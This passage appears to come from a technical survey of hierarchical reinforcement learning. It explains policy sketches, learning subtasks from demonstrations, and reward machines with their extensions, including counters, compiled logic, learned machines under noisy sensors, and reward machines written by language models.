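Even end-to-end learners depend on structure that people write into the reward. Berner and colleagues chose the rewards for gold and towers with the help of people who knew Dota. In Atari, the makers of the games had already chosen the points, and in Montezuma's Revenge the 100 points for a key and the 300 for a door mark stages of the task. DQN's developers counted every gain as 1 and every loss as $-1$ during training so that the same settings would work across games. This gave the door the same reward as the key.

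## How little structure does a deep learner need?

A policy sketch gives the learner only a list of subtask names. In 2017, Andreas and colleagues tested whether such a list is enough to help a deep learner.

### One network per name

The sketch for the bridge is "get iron, get wood, use factory". Each name has its own small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units. The network takes a description of the current state and outputs a probability for each action, including a special STOP action. The agent follows the "get iron" network until it samples STOP, then the "get wood" network until the next STOP, then the "use factory" network. Each network is therefore an option that can start anywhere and ends with STOP.

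Tasks whose sketches contain the same name share the network for that name. The ten crafting sketches have 32 entries but only eight different names, so the agent trains eight networks. Sharing helps determine what behaviour each name stands for. The sketch for planks is "get wood, use toolshed", and the sketch for sticks is "get wood, use workbench". The "get wood" network receives the state of the world but not the name of the task, so its output can't depend on which station comes next. If it went on to use the toolshed, it would complete the planks task but waste the wood needed in the sticks task. Picking up wood and stopping works for both. With only one task, nothing would favour stopping there, and the first network could learn to do the whole task. "Use bridge" and "use axe" each occur in only one sketch, so their networks don't benefit from sharing.

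### Learning from the final reward

The agent attempts a batch of tasks, records every step, and then adjusts the weights $\theta_b$ of the network for each name $b$:

$$\theta_b \leftarrow \theta_b + \frac{\alpha}{D} \sum_i \nabla_{\theta_b} \log \pi_b(a_i \mid s_i)\,\big(q_i - c_\tau(s_i)\big)$$

The sum covers the steps on which that network chose the action, and $D$ is the size of the batch. The gradient is the change in weights that would make the chosen action more likely. $q_i$ is the return that followed the action, and $c_\tau(s_i)$ is the return that a separate function, the critic, predicted for task $\tau$. The action becomes more likely if the return was higher than predicted and less likely if it was lower.

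Suppose the agent picks up iron and finishes the bridge six steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return for the pickup is $0.9^6$, or about 0.53. If the critic predicted 0.30, the difference is 0.23, and the "get iron" network becomes more likely to repeat the pickup, even though picking up the iron gave no immediate reward.

There is one critic for each task rather than one for each subtask name, because the same subtask can lead to very different returns. Picking up wood is worth about 0.66 if the agent finishes a plank four steps later, but only about 0.05 if it takes another 29 steps to reach a gem. A critic for "get wood" would predict perhaps 0.35, so every gem attempt would fall below the prediction, however well it went, and every finished plank would exceed it. These errors cancel out on average, but they make the updates noisier. When Andreas and colleagues replaced the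 critics with a constant, the agent performed less than half as well as the full version after 3 million attempts. Making the prediction depend on either the task or the state helped, and using both worked best.

The other important part of the training is a curriculum that starts with the shortest sketches. In the crafting world, these are the two-name sketches for making planks, sticks, cloth and rope. Once the average reward on each of these tasks reaches 0.8, the agent adds the sketches with three names, and so on. By the time it first tries the bridge, the "get wood" network has practised on planks and sticks, and the "use factory" network has practised on cloth. Only the "get iron" network is untrained. It has to find iron by chance and then stop, but the other two networks have a reasonable chance of doing the rest.

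The agent also practises most on the tasks it does worst. It samples each task in proportion to 1 minus its average reward, so a task with an average reward of 0.1 comes up nine times as often as one with an average of 0.9. Both parts of the curriculum improved learning.

### The same sketch as an input

Andreas and colleagues tested the method in the crafting world and two other environments. One is a maze of rooms with keys and locked doors, where a sketch lists directions such as "left, down". The other is a simulation of a four-legged robot on a winding cliff path. The robot has to learn to control its joints before it can follow an instruction like "north".

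They compared the method with several others. The most informative alternative was a joint network that handled all the tasks and received the complete sketch as part of its input. The table shows the share of crafting tasks that each method completed:

| Method | All ten tasks | New tasks, sketch given, no practice | New tasks, no sketch, with practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network per name | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
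| Joint network, sketch as input | 0.49 | 0.01 | not applicable |
| One network per task | 0.44 | not applicable | 0.01 |
| Option-critic | 0.47 | not applicable | 0.42 |

The joint network had the same sketches but did little better than the methods without them. The sketches therefore helped because they determined which network was in control. The method with one network per name also earned the most reward in the maze and on the cliff.

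The last two columns show results on two tasks, making a bed and making an axe, that Andreas and colleagues left out of training. In the first test, the agent received the new sketches and ran its existing networks in the order the sketches gave. The joint network failed almost completely because it had overfitted to the sketches it had trained on. In the second test, the agent received no sketch and had to find a good sequence by trial and error, choosing among names instead of single actions. Option-critic, which learns its own options, scored 0.42 here, so a learner without any names can also acquire reusable skills.

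The test with new sketches was somewhat easier than it sounds. The sketch for the axe, "get wood, use workbench, get iron, use toolshed", is also the start of the sketch for the gem, which was still in the training set. Only the bed required a sequence that the agent had never practised as a whole.

Andreas and colleagues also built a "Q automaton", a deep version of Parr and Russell's abstract machines, in which one network estimates Q-values from the state and the current subtask's name. It did considerably worse than the separate networks in all three environments, even though they reported results from its best iteration. They argue that such methods need strong assumptions about the reward and the description of the state, because a single representation of value has to cover all subtasks and contexts.

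This is weak evidence against partial programs in general. The automaton used only the sketch, while the ten-line bridge program also contains tests and fixed actions, such as performing "use" on arrival. The automaton also differed from the winning method by using Q-learning and a single network, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences.

### What a sketch leaves out

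A sketch fixes the order of subtasks and has no branches or loops, so it can't express "if the river is frozen, skip the bridge" or "collect wood until you have enough". A network can make some of these decisions because its actions depend on the state, but the designer can't specify them in the sketch. In the maze, the sketch always gives a route that works, but a shorter one may exist.

The agent must run the networks in the given order, but it can collect the items in a different one. On the earlier line, with wood at 2, iron at 10 and the factory at 12, the "get iron" network could learn to pick up the wood as it passes. The "get wood" network would then only have to output STOP, and the walk would take 12 steps instead of 28. No other task would discourage this, because the agent looks for iron with an empty inventory only in the bridge and gold tasks, and both need wood. But this freedom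 also means that nothing forces a network to do what its name describes, which matters if people rely on the names to understand the agent.

Nothing checks that a subtask is complete, either. If the "get wood" network stops without any wood, the agent moves on to the factory anyway and can't go back.

A network can complete its subtask but end in a state from which the next network performs poorly. *SkillWeave* (2026) describes this problem for robot skills that engineers train separately, where one skill may end with the arm in a position from which the next has never started. It samples several possible movements near the end of a skill and chooses the one that brings the robot closest to the starting positions in the next skill's training data. Sketch learners are somewhat less prone to this problem because their networks practise in sequence, but a new sketch can still make a network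 start from an unfamiliar state.

### Replacing trial and error with demonstrations

Shiarlis, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2018), in *TACO*, gave the learner recordings of finished tasks, each with its sketch but with no marks to show where one subtask ends and the next begins. A 20-step recording of the bridge can be cut into three parts in 171 ways. TACO considers all of them at once, using a running calculation:

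$$\alpha_t(l) = \pi_l(a_t \mid s_t)\big[\alpha_{t-1}(l-1)\,\pi_{l-1}(\text{STOP} \mid s_t) + \alpha_{t-1}(l)\,(1 - \pi_l(\text{STOP} \mid s_t))\big]$$

Here $\alpha_t(l)$ measures how well the networks fit the first $t$ steps if the agent is now on the $l$th name in the sketch. The agent can be on that name because the previous network has just stopped or because the current one hasn't stopped yet. Training raises the value for the last step and last name, which improves the networks and the cuts together.

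In the crafting world, TACO assigned 95.6% of the steps to the right subtask. Two versions of a simpler method, which fixes the cuts before training the networks, scored 41.4% and 57.1%. With enough recordings, TACO did nearly as well as a learner given the correct cuts. In a test where a simulated robot arm typed PINs, TACO did better than that learner once it had 1,000 recordings, possibly because considering many cuts prevented overfitting. The crafting recordings came from a trained agent with near-optimal performance, so they were cleaner than most human demonstrations. *PLOTS* (2019), which extends sketches to recordings that don't include the actions, points out that Shiarlis and colleagues did not compare TACO with methods that discover subtasks without sketches.

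Shiarlis and colleagues named the fixed order as a constraint to remove. *Learning Rational Subgoals from Demonstrations and Instructions* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2023) allows descriptions with "then", "or" and "and", where "and" means in any order. The description of the bridge task becomes "(get wood and get iron) then use factory". The system also learns a classifier for each name that tests whether the subgoal is true in a given state, so the names are grounded without a hand-written detector. However, the planner that uses these classifiers needs an accurate model of what every action does, and a sketch learner doesn't need such a model.

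### Inferring the names as well

Someone still has to write a sketch for each recording. Sharma, Torralba and Andreas (2021), in *Skill Induction and Planning with Latent Language*, reduced this work with a small pretrained language model. They used about 21,000 recordings of household tasks in a simulator, only 2,000 of which had written step-by-step descriptions. Their program cuts the recordings into parts, writes an English description for each part that lacks one, retrains on the result and repeats. Any English phrase can name a part, so the names no longer have to come from a fixed vocabulary.

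The model predicted exactly the right actions for 56% of subtasks when it had 10% of the descriptions, and for 58% when it had all of them. Without pretraining on ordinary text, the figure fell to 49%. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model already contains knowledge of how plans are usually structured, for example that slicing a tomato first requires finding a knife.

Despite those subtask scores, the system on its own completed 0% of tasks from start to finish, largely because the recordings never showed how to search a house for an object. With a specialised navigation module, it completed 16.1%.

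More recent methods need no descriptions. *Open-World Skill Discovery from Unsegmented Demonstrations* (2025) cuts Minecraft videos wherever a model that predicts the player's next action suddenly becomes less accurate, on the assumption that the player has switched to another task. Training on these pieces improved two agents' performance on short tasks by 63.7% and 52.1%, but improved the hierarchical agents built on them by only 11.3% and 20.8% on long tasks.

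Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery*, also look for larger units. Their program groups similar stretches of video into numbered skills, then replaces any pair of skills that keeps recurring with a new symbol, and repeats this with the new symbols. On the crafting sketches, this procedure would combine "get wood" and "use workbench", then add "get iron" and "use toolshed", and so find that making an axe is part of getting the gem. The user supplies only the maximum number of skills. They report better hierarchies than two earlier methods that were given the correct order of subtasks, but they present faster reinforcement learning only as a proof of concept. The skills have numbers instead of names, so a person has to work out what each one does.

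### Names for robot movements

In robotics, a vision-language model, which takes images and text, can write the list of names. *Learning Semantic Atomic Skills for Multi-Task Robotic Manipulation* (2025) cuts demonstrations wherever the gripper opens or closes and has such a model name each piece. In *InSight*, Wang, Osterberg and colleagues (2026) have the model first list the expected movements, such as "close gripper" and "lift upward", and then match them to the recording. The resulting cuts were on average about 0.3 seconds from those a person made.

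Wang and colleagues then trained a robot model on the pieces, using each name as the instruction. They added an output for progress through the current movement, which serves the same purpose as STOP. The robot stopped after the named movement in all 16 trials, while a model trained on whole recordings continued with the rest of the task every time. Using some further movements that it had practised by itself, the robot opened a bottle and poured out the contents in 80% of trials. This took a sequence of 14 named movements, which nobody had demonstrated in full. The stopping signal was less reliable in unfamiliar situations. A robot that had learned to approach closed drawers sometimes failed to stop at the handle of an open one and pushed it shut, so Wang and colleagues had the vision-language model check when the movement was complete.

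Large robot models without this kind of separation can fail much as the joint network did in 2017. *Same Scene, Different Task* (Yang, Na and colleagues, 2026) found that models which had learned to put a yellow cube on a yellow plate and a green cube on a green plate often struggled to put the yellow cube on the green plate. One cause is that the camera image is usually enough to identify the demonstration, so the model can learn to ignore the instruction. The researchers paired familiar images with new instructions and trained the model's internal representation of the current skill to work in other demonstrations of that skill. This improved success on new combinations for three robot models in simulation, and for one of them on a real robot.

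## What changes when the structure is written into the reward?

A reward machine specifies how the reward depends on what has happened so far and leaves the agent free to take any action, whereas a policy sketch determines which network is in control. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018. Unlike a sketch, a reward machine needs a detector for every event it uses, but it can describe branches, loops and steps that may come in any order.

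### The bridge in five stages

A reward machine is a finite-state machine, written as:

$$\langle U, u_0, F, \delta_u, \delta_r \rangle$$

$U$ is a finite set of machine states, $u_0$ is the starting state, and $F$ is a set of final states that end the task. The function $\delta_u$ gives the next machine state and $\delta_r$ gives the reward. At each step, the labelling function $L(s, a, s')$ returns the set of events that just happened. The bridge needs three events, "got wood", "got iron" and "used factory", which occur when the agent performs "use" at a tree, a deposit and the factory respectively. "Used factory" occurs even if the agent has no materials.

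| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Got wood | Wood only | 0 |
| Start | Got iron | Iron only | 0 |
| Wood only | Got iron | Both | 0 |
| Iron only | Got wood | Both | 0 |
| Both | Used factory | Done | 1 |

Any other event leaves the machine in its current state and earns no reward. To keep the agent out of the water, a designer could add an event for stepping into it and a sixth state, "failed", which ends the attempt without a reward.

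This is a *simple* reward machine, in which every transition yields a number. In the general version, each machine state supplies a whole reward function, so the reward can also depend on details such as the force a robot applies to its joints. The set of final states can be empty, which suits tasks with no end, such as patrolling.

Suppose the agent observes only its position on the grid. It stands at the factory, performs "use", and is still at the factory afterwards. This step earns 1 if the agent has already collected wood and iron, and 0 otherwise. The reward therefore depends on the agent's history, and no function of the form $r(s, a, s')$ can express it. But the machine state records everything about the history that affects the reward. If the agent treats each pair of environment state and machine state as one state, the transition rule before the task ends is:

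$$p(\langle s', u' \rangle \mid \langle s, u \rangle, a) = \begin{cases} p(s' \mid s, a) & \text{if } u' = \delta_u(u, L(s, a, s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Neither this rule nor the reward depends on anything before the current pair, so the pairs form an ordinary Markov decision process. The state in the plain version of the task had to include the inventory for the same reason. Any standard learning method can work with the pairs, and Toro Icarte and colleagues use this approach as their baseline. It tracks the machine state but doesn't otherwise use the machine. They propose three ways to make further use of it.

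### Replaying a step from every machine state

The first method, counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), uses the fact that the agent can look up what the machine would have done in any of its states. After each real step from $s$ to $s'$, the agent goes through every non-final machine state $\bar{u}$, works out the reward $\bar{r}$ and the next machine state $\bar{u}'$, and learns from the result as if it had happened:

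$$Q(s, \bar{u}, a) \leftarrow Q(s, \bar{u}, a) + \alpha\,\big[\,\bar{r} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', \bar{u}', a') - Q(s, \bar{u}, a)\,\big]$$

Suppose an agent with no materials wanders to the factory and performs "use". Nothing happens, and nothing would have happened from "wood only" or "iron only" either. From "both", however, the same step would have finished the bridge and earned a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 0.5 and all estimates starting at zero, the estimate for using the factory in the "both" state rises to 0.5, although the agent has never held a piece of wood. As the agent keeps wandering, the usual updates spread this value back from the factory, so it may already know the way there when it first has both materials.

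CRM combined with tabular Q-learning still converges to an optimal policy, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. In each replayed step, $s'$ actually followed from $s$ and $a$, and the probability of this doesn't depend on the machine state. Each replayed step therefore has the right probability, and the standard proof for Q-learning applies unchanged. The replay would mislead the agent if the world responded differently at different stages, for instance if the factory jammed whenever someone used it without materials. The environment state would then have to include the inventory, and the agent could no longer use a step taken without materials to learn about a step taken with them.

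The original 2018 algorithm, QRM, works the same way but keeps a separate set of estimates for each machine state. QRM and CRM are identical when the estimates are stored in tables. With neural networks, CRM is easier to program because it trains only one network, but that network has to be bigger. In one comparison, CRM needed three layers of 1,024 units to match QRM's separate networks, which had six layers of 64 units each.

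### One option per edge

The second method, hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM), turns the machine into a set of options, one for each transition from one machine state to another. The bridge task has five options. One gets wood when the agent has nothing, and another gets wood when it already has iron. An option receives a bonus when it causes its transition, and ends as soon as the machine state changes. A higher-level policy chooses among the options available in the current machine state. All the options learn from every step, through the same kind of replay as in CRM.

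The higher-level policy also depends on the agent's position, so it can learn to fetch the wood first when the wood is closer. But each option is trained only to reach its own transition as soon as possible. In the earlier example with a tree on each side of the agent, the "get wood" option goes to the nearer tree, away from the factory. MAXQ's recursively optimal learner makes the same mistake, and more training doesn't correct it. HRM can therefore settle on a suboptimal policy, even when it stores its values in tables.

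### Bonuses calculated from the machine

The third method is reward shaping with potentials that a program computes from the machine, so the designer doesn't have to choose them. It works only for simple reward machines. The program treats the machine as a small decision problem of its own, in which the agent can bring about any event at will, and calculates the value of each machine state by repeating this update until nothing changes:

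$$v(u) \leftarrow \max_{\sigma} \big[\,\delta_r(u, \sigma) + \gamma\, v(\delta_u(u, \sigma))\,\big]$$

Here $\sigma$ stands for a set of events. With a discount factor of 0.9, "both" has a value of 1, because one more event earns the reward. "Wood only" and "iron only" are one event further away, so their value is 0.9, and the value of "start" is 0.81. The potential of each state is minus its value, except that final states have a potential of 0. Moving from $u$ to $u'$ then earns the usual extra reward of $\gamma\,\Phi(u') - \Phi(u)$.

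| Machine state | Potential | Extra reward for each step spent there | Extra reward for stepping into the water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $-0.81$ | 0.081 | 0.81 |
| Wood only, iron only | $-0.9$ | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Both | $-1$ | 0.1 | 1 |

The minus sign explains the third column. The agent earns slightly more per step at each later stage, which gives it a reason to move on. With positive potentials, it would lose 0.081 per step at the start and 0.1 per step once it had both materials. Collecting a material gives no extra reward, and finishing the bridge adds 1 to the normal reward of 1.

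If the designer has added the "failed" state for the water, the last column shows a flaw. Failing brings a large immediate bonus, just as finishing does, because the shaping theorem requires all final states to have the same potential. The best policy doesn't change, because shaping adds the same total of 0.81 to the ordinary return whether the agent builds well, walks straight into the water, or stands still at the start forever, collecting $0.081 / (1 - 0.9) = 0.81$. But a learner that doesn't know this yet sees an immediate 0.81 for the water, compared with 0.081 for staying at the start and nothing for collecting a material. In their experiments with tables, Toro Icarte and colleagues started every estimate at 2, which should have reduced the problem by making untried actions look better than failure.

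### From an office to a running robot

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested the methods in four environments. The first is a small office on a grid, where the agent fetches coffee and mail or patrols four locations without stepping on decorations. CRM quickly learned to do all four tasks optimally and far outperformed the baseline. HRM learned faster at first but settled on worse policies. When the agent had only one task to learn, the baseline was closer to CRM, because replay no longer carried experience from other tasks.

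In the crafting world, which has ten tasks including the bridge, the methods ranked the same but differed much more, because the rewards there are sparser. Shaping helped CRM and the baseline in both grids. It made HRM worse, and the researchers could not explain why.

In the third environment, the water world, the agent is a ball that must touch coloured balls in a given order while they all move around a box. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so neural networks replaced the tables. CRM again found the best policies. When the agents learned all ten tasks together, shaping made every method worse.

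The last environment is HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot with six joints. In one task, it has to run back and forth between two points as often as it can in 1,000 steps, with a reward for each completed lap. CRM averaged about nine laps by the end of training and HRM about six. CRM did better because its robot learned to brake before it reached a point, while the HRM robot arrived at full speed and overshot. The baseline, a standard method for continuous control called DDPG, was no better than random after 30 million steps.

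The second HalfCheetah task was designed to reverse the ranking, and it did. The robot has to run to a distant point, passing four others on the way, and the reward comes only at the end. HRM got there in under 90 steps. CRM took 120 steps in some runs, but was unreliable. In the lap task, a robot that stumbles back to the point it has just left still learns something, since another machine state would have rewarded that step. On a one-way run, no machine state gives a reward until the robot reaches the end, so there is nothing useful to replay. HRM's options, by contrast, receive a bonus at every point along the way.

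These gains in experience cost computing time, because CRM makes one update for every machine state and HRM one for every transition. The table shows average running times:

| Environment | Baseline | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, one task | 2.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 16.1 seconds |
| Crafting, one task | 0.9 minutes | 6.3 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Crafting, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
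| Water world, one task | 3.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.8 hours |
| Water world, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |
| HalfCheetah, laps | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.2 hours |
| HalfCheetah, one-way run | 7.1 hours | 7.4 hours | 5.7 hours |

With ten crafting tasks, CRM took about 38 times as long as the baseline because it replayed each step for every machine state of every task. Where simulation takes little compute, CRM is a poor choice unless the baseline would never find the reward. The updates can run in parallel, which narrows the gap on a graphics processor. In HalfCheetah, the baseline wasn't the fastest in either task.

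### Counting

A reward machine has a fixed number of states, which limits how much of the history it can track. Suppose the task is to collect any number of planks, ring a bell, and then lay exactly as many planks as were collected. There are eleven possible counts from 0 to 10, so a machine with ten states must be in the same state after two of them. It then gives the same reward for laying a given number of planks in either case, so it must either reward a wrong number or fail to reward a right one. A machine with more states has the same problem with larger numbers of planks. Formally, a reward machine can distinguish only histories that regular expressions can describe.

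*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters to the machine. A transition can raise or lower a counter, or depend on whether it is zero. For the planks, one counter and two states before the end are enough. The machine adds 1 for each plank collected, subtracts 1 for each plank laid after the bell, and gives the reward when the counter returns to zero. A reward machine is the special case in which the counters never change. Two counters are enough to simulate any computer program.

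In one test, Bester and colleagues use an office task in which the agent collects a random amount of mail, makes one coffee for each person with mail, and delivers everything. Their automaton has three non-terminal states and two counters, however much mail there is. An ordinary reward machine needs a separate state for every combination of stage and counter values, and they had to write complex programs to generate such machines.

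The designer therefore has much less to write and check, but the agent may have just as much to learn. Its table still has an entry for every counter value, and replay has to cover all these values, or at least those seen so far. Bester and colleagues report that agents using their automaton learned to match two counts from fewer interactions than agents using reward machines. However, they trained a separate reward machine for each count. A single, larger reward machine could have covered every count up to a fixed maximum, so part of the difference may come from training several policies instead of one.

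### Compiling formulas and plans

Designers don't have to draw the machine themselves. Many researchers specify tasks in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as $\Diamond$ ("at some point from now on") and $\Box$ ("always") to ordinary logic. In this notation, the bridge task is:

$$\Diamond(\text{wood} \wedge \Diamond\,\text{factory}) \wedge \Diamond(\text{iron} \wedge \Diamond\,\text{factory})$$

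The formula requires the agent to use the factory after getting wood and after getting iron, and the later of these uses comes after both. A program can turn the formula into a machine by working out what remains to be done after each event. After "got wood", only $\Diamond(\text{iron} \wedge \Diamond\,\text{factory})$ remains, which is the "wood only" state. After "got iron" as well, only $\Diamond\,\text{factory}$ remains, which is "both". This gives the same five states as before, and adding $\Box \neg \text{water}$ produces the "failed" state.

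Before reward machines, researchers commonly compiled such formulas into automata, rewarded the agent for reaching an accepting state, and used ordinary reinforcement learning over pairs of environment and automaton states. In 2019, Camacho and colleagues proposed translating many specification languages into reward machines. Designers could then write in whichever language they preferred, and any improvement in learning from reward machines would benefit them all, whichever language they used.

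A formula can describe the goal correctly and still be unhelpful. For example, "At some point, there is a bridge" compiles into a machine with only two states, "start" and "done". CRM then has a single state to replay from, which makes it equivalent to Q-learning. In *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024) point out that machines compiled from abstract formulas may expose little of a task's structure, while more informative formulas are hard to write and may impose an unnecessary order on the steps.

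They also note that CRM is guaranteed to converge to the best policy for the machine, which may not be the best for the task the designer had in mind. In their version of the crafting world, the agent can also build a rope bridge from wood and grass at the toolshed. If the earlier line, with wood at 2, iron at 10 and the factory at 12, also has grass at 3 and a toolshed at 5, the rope bridge takes 5 steps of walking and the iron bridge takes 12. But the five-state machine gives no reward for a rope bridge, so the agent will never learn to build one on purpose.

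Varricchione and colleagues use a planner to generate the reward machine. The designer describes what each abstract action, such as "get grass", requires and changes. Illanes and colleagues had earlier generated a reward machine from a single plan, and found that a plan with some steps left unordered worked better than a strict sequence. Varricchione and colleagues instead compute all the partially ordered plans for the goal and build one machine that permits all of them.

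Varricchione and colleagues prove that the best policy under this machine earns at least as much as the best policy under a machine made from any single plan. If the designer's description captures every relevant feature of the environment, it earns as much as the best policy for the original task. In three crafting tasks, their agents also earned more than agents with single-plan machines. However, if the designer leaves the toolshed out of the description, the machine again leaves out the rope bridge. The number of plans can also grow exponentially with the number of abstract actions, although Varricchione and colleagues expect it to be small in most cases.

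Large machines can also be split into smaller ones. In 2023, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues developed hierarchies of reward machines, in which one machine can call another. The machine for getting the gold could call the bridge machine instead of repeating its states.

### Learning the machine from experience

An agent can also learn the machine itself. It starts with a machine that does nothing, attempts the task, and records the events of each attempt as a trace, such as "got iron, used factory, got wood, used factory". It also records whether the attempt succeeded, failed or ran out of time. A separate program looks for a small machine that classifies all the traces correctly. If a later attempt contradicts the machine, the program searches again with the new trace included. ISA, a method that Furelos-Blanco and colleagues published in 2021, provably finds a correct machine in finitely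 many steps.

The designer still has to supply the events, and most such methods assume that the labelling function never makes a mistake. Toro Icarte and colleagues called this assumption unrealistic for many real problems and left open how to handle unreliable detectors. Even an accurate detector is hard to trust when the event is rare. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office with 108 squares, two of which have coffee machines. If the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee, the chance that the agent is at a coffee machine when the sensor detects one is only 65%, because so many squares without coffee can produce a false alarm.

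Their method, Prob-IRM, therefore never commits to one machine state. The agent keeps a probability for each state and updates these probabilities after every step:

$$\tilde{u}_{t+1}(u') = \sum_{u,\, L} P(L \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\, \tilde{u}_t(u)\, \mathbf{1}[\delta_u(u, L) = u']$$

The sum covers every current machine state $u$ and every possible set of events $L$, and the last factor is 1 if that combination leads to $u'$ and 0 if it doesn't. After the coffee detection, the agent assigns a probability of about 65% to "has coffee" and 35% to "start". Its policy network receives these probabilities along with the observation.

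To learn the machine, Prob-IRM draws ten possible clean traces from each noisy one and gives more weight to the more frequent traces. A search program then looks for the machine that minimizes its own length plus the total weight of the traces it gets wrong. The search can therefore treat an odd trace as a sensor error when explaining it would take a more complicated machine. The signals telling the agent when an attempt has ended and whether it succeeded are free of noise.

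Parac and colleagues tested detections that were right 100%, 90% or 80% of the time. In most tests, only the sensors for the first required events were unreliable. Prob-IRM matched agents with a perfect hand-written machine on two office delivery tasks and came close to them in the water world, although it usually took longer because it had to find the machine first. On the harder office task of visiting four locations in order, it succeeded reliably at 100% and 90% but fell behind at 80%. ISA did well in most tests with perfect sensors and much worse with noisy ones.

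A recurrent network, which has its own memory but no reward machine, failed all three office tasks, learned more slowly than Prob-IRM on two water tasks, and made no progress on the third. The comparison isn't quite even, because the agents with machines received shaping rewards and the recurrent network did not. But on the simplest office task, Prob-IRM reached a similar final level with and without shaping, so shaping doesn't explain the whole difference.

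Two further tests came closer to the conditions a real labelling function would face. In the first, all the sensors relevant to the coffee task were unreliable, and the learned machine did better than the hand-written one. Small probabilities that the task was finished added up during an attempt, so the hand-written machine could end the attempt too early. The learned machine accumulated them more slowly. In the second, trained classifiers replaced the artificial sensors. Neither machine allowed the agent to perform at its best, but the learned one was only slightly behind.

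The length of the task set a clearer limit. When detections were right 80% of the time, agents learned to visit up to three locations in order, did worse with four, and mostly failed with five. The chance of recording a successful attempt without errors falls exponentially with the number of steps, so the search program gets too few good examples. The search also slows down, going from a negligible share of the training time on the simplest task to an average of 27%, and as much as 75%, when the agent had to visit four locations with the least reliable sensors.

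A learned machine can also be correct and contain almost no structure. Parac and colleagues describe an office that the agent can enter only after visiting the coffee machine, so every successful trace includes the coffee. But the smallest machine that fits all the traces includes only the office. The same would happen with the bridge if "used factory" occurred only when the agent had both materials. The smallest correct machine would go straight from "start" to "done", and a designer who wanted the agent to know about wood and iron would have to add them.

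## Can language models write reward machines?

The designer of a reward machine has to write both the automaton, with its stages and rewards, and the labelling function. For the bridge, the automaton is a five-row table, and the task description contains almost everything in that table. The labelling function has to detect that the agent has just picked up wood, which also requires some access to the environment.

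According to *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machine* (2024) used a language model only to give feedback to a separate program that searched for the reward machine. In *ARM-FM*, the language model wrote both parts itself.

### A generator and a critic

ARM-FM gives a language model a description of the task and asks it for a reward machine with as few states as possible. A second model, the critic, checks the draft for problems such as unreachable states, missing penalties for lost progress, and rewards that the agent could exploit. The first model then revises the machine, and the two models repeat this for several rounds. A person can take the critic's place in any round.

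The models then write and check a Python function for each event. The prompt lists what the code may read from the environment's program, such as the agent's position and the object it is carrying.

The language model also writes an instruction for each machine state, such as "find iron" for the state "wood only". ARM-FM turns the current instruction into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for phrases with similar meanings. The policy receives this embedding along with the observation. Practice at picking up a blue key can therefore help with picking up a red one, even if the two instructions come from different machines. In a policy sketch, by contrast, two subtasks share a network only if they have exactly the same name.

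The agent receives the machine's rewards in addition to the environment's own. In DoorKey, where the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, the generated machine gives 0.2 for the key, 0.3 for the door and 1 for the goal. It subtracts 0.2 if the agent drops the key before opening the door.

### Four test environments

Creus Castanyer and colleagues added the machines to four standard deep learning methods and averaged the results over three random seeds. GPT-4o wrote the machines for the first three environments in the table, and open models wrote those for XLand.

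| Environment | Learner | Compared with | Result with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid: rooms, keys and doors | DQN | DQN alone, DQN with a curiosity bonus, a language model choosing actions | Near-perfect reward on three hard tasks, where the others made no progress |
| Craftium: a 3D world like Minecraft | PPO | PPO alone | Consistently mined a diamond, while PPO alone made minimal progress |
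| Meta-World: a simulated robot arm | SAC | SAC with only the final reward | Higher success on most tasks |
| XLand-MiniGrid: many small grid tasks | Rainbow DQN | The same learner without the rewards, the embeddings or both | Performance stayed high with ten tasks at once |

The XLand comparison shows that the rewards and the embeddings both matter. An agent with only the embeddings had too little reward to learn from, and one with only the rewards didn't know which subtask it was on. In a separate demonstration, a trained agent completed a new combination of familiar subtasks without further practice when given a reward machine for that combination.

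People corrected some of the machines. In KeyCorridor, one of the three hard MiniGrid tasks, the original machine gave too few rewards, so a person suggested rewarding the agent for crossing doors or entering new rooms. In Meta-World, the original rewards led the robot to grasp an object without moving it to its destination, so a person changed the sizes of the rewards. The Craftium machine needed no correction, perhaps because GPT-4o had already learned the order of materials in Minecraft.

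The experiments show that the generated reward machines help a learner with sparse rewards, but not whether an expert's would have worked better, because none of the baselines used a hand-written one.

To test reliability, Creus Castanyer and colleagues had open models of various sizes write reward machines, instructions and labelling code for 1,000 XLand tasks, without human correction. Larger models were correct more often. Mistral-Small was better at writing the machines than at writing the labelling code. However, a language model judged correctness, and it came from the same Qwen family as one of the strongest generators.

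### Labels from images

Parac and Ardon (2026) object that ARM-FM builds its labelling functions from the environment's source code, because a robot with a camera can't look up a variable to find out whether a drawer is open. Their system, RM-VLM, instead gives a vision-language model images and a question about one event or condition at a time, such as "Is the drawer open?" Querying a large model at every step would be impractical, so they train a small network on its answers and use that network while the agent acts.

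The same model, Gemma-4-31B, writes the list of events and the machines. Parac and Ardon tested this ten times on each of 12 tasks and compared each machine with an expert's. They counted two machines as equivalent if the same sequences of up to 15 steps completed the task in both.

| What Gemma had to write | Equivalent machines |
|---|---|
| A machine for each independent part of the task, using the expert's events | 120 of 120 |
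| The events as well as the separate machines | 114 of 120 |
| One machine for the whole task, using the expert's events | 87 of 120 |

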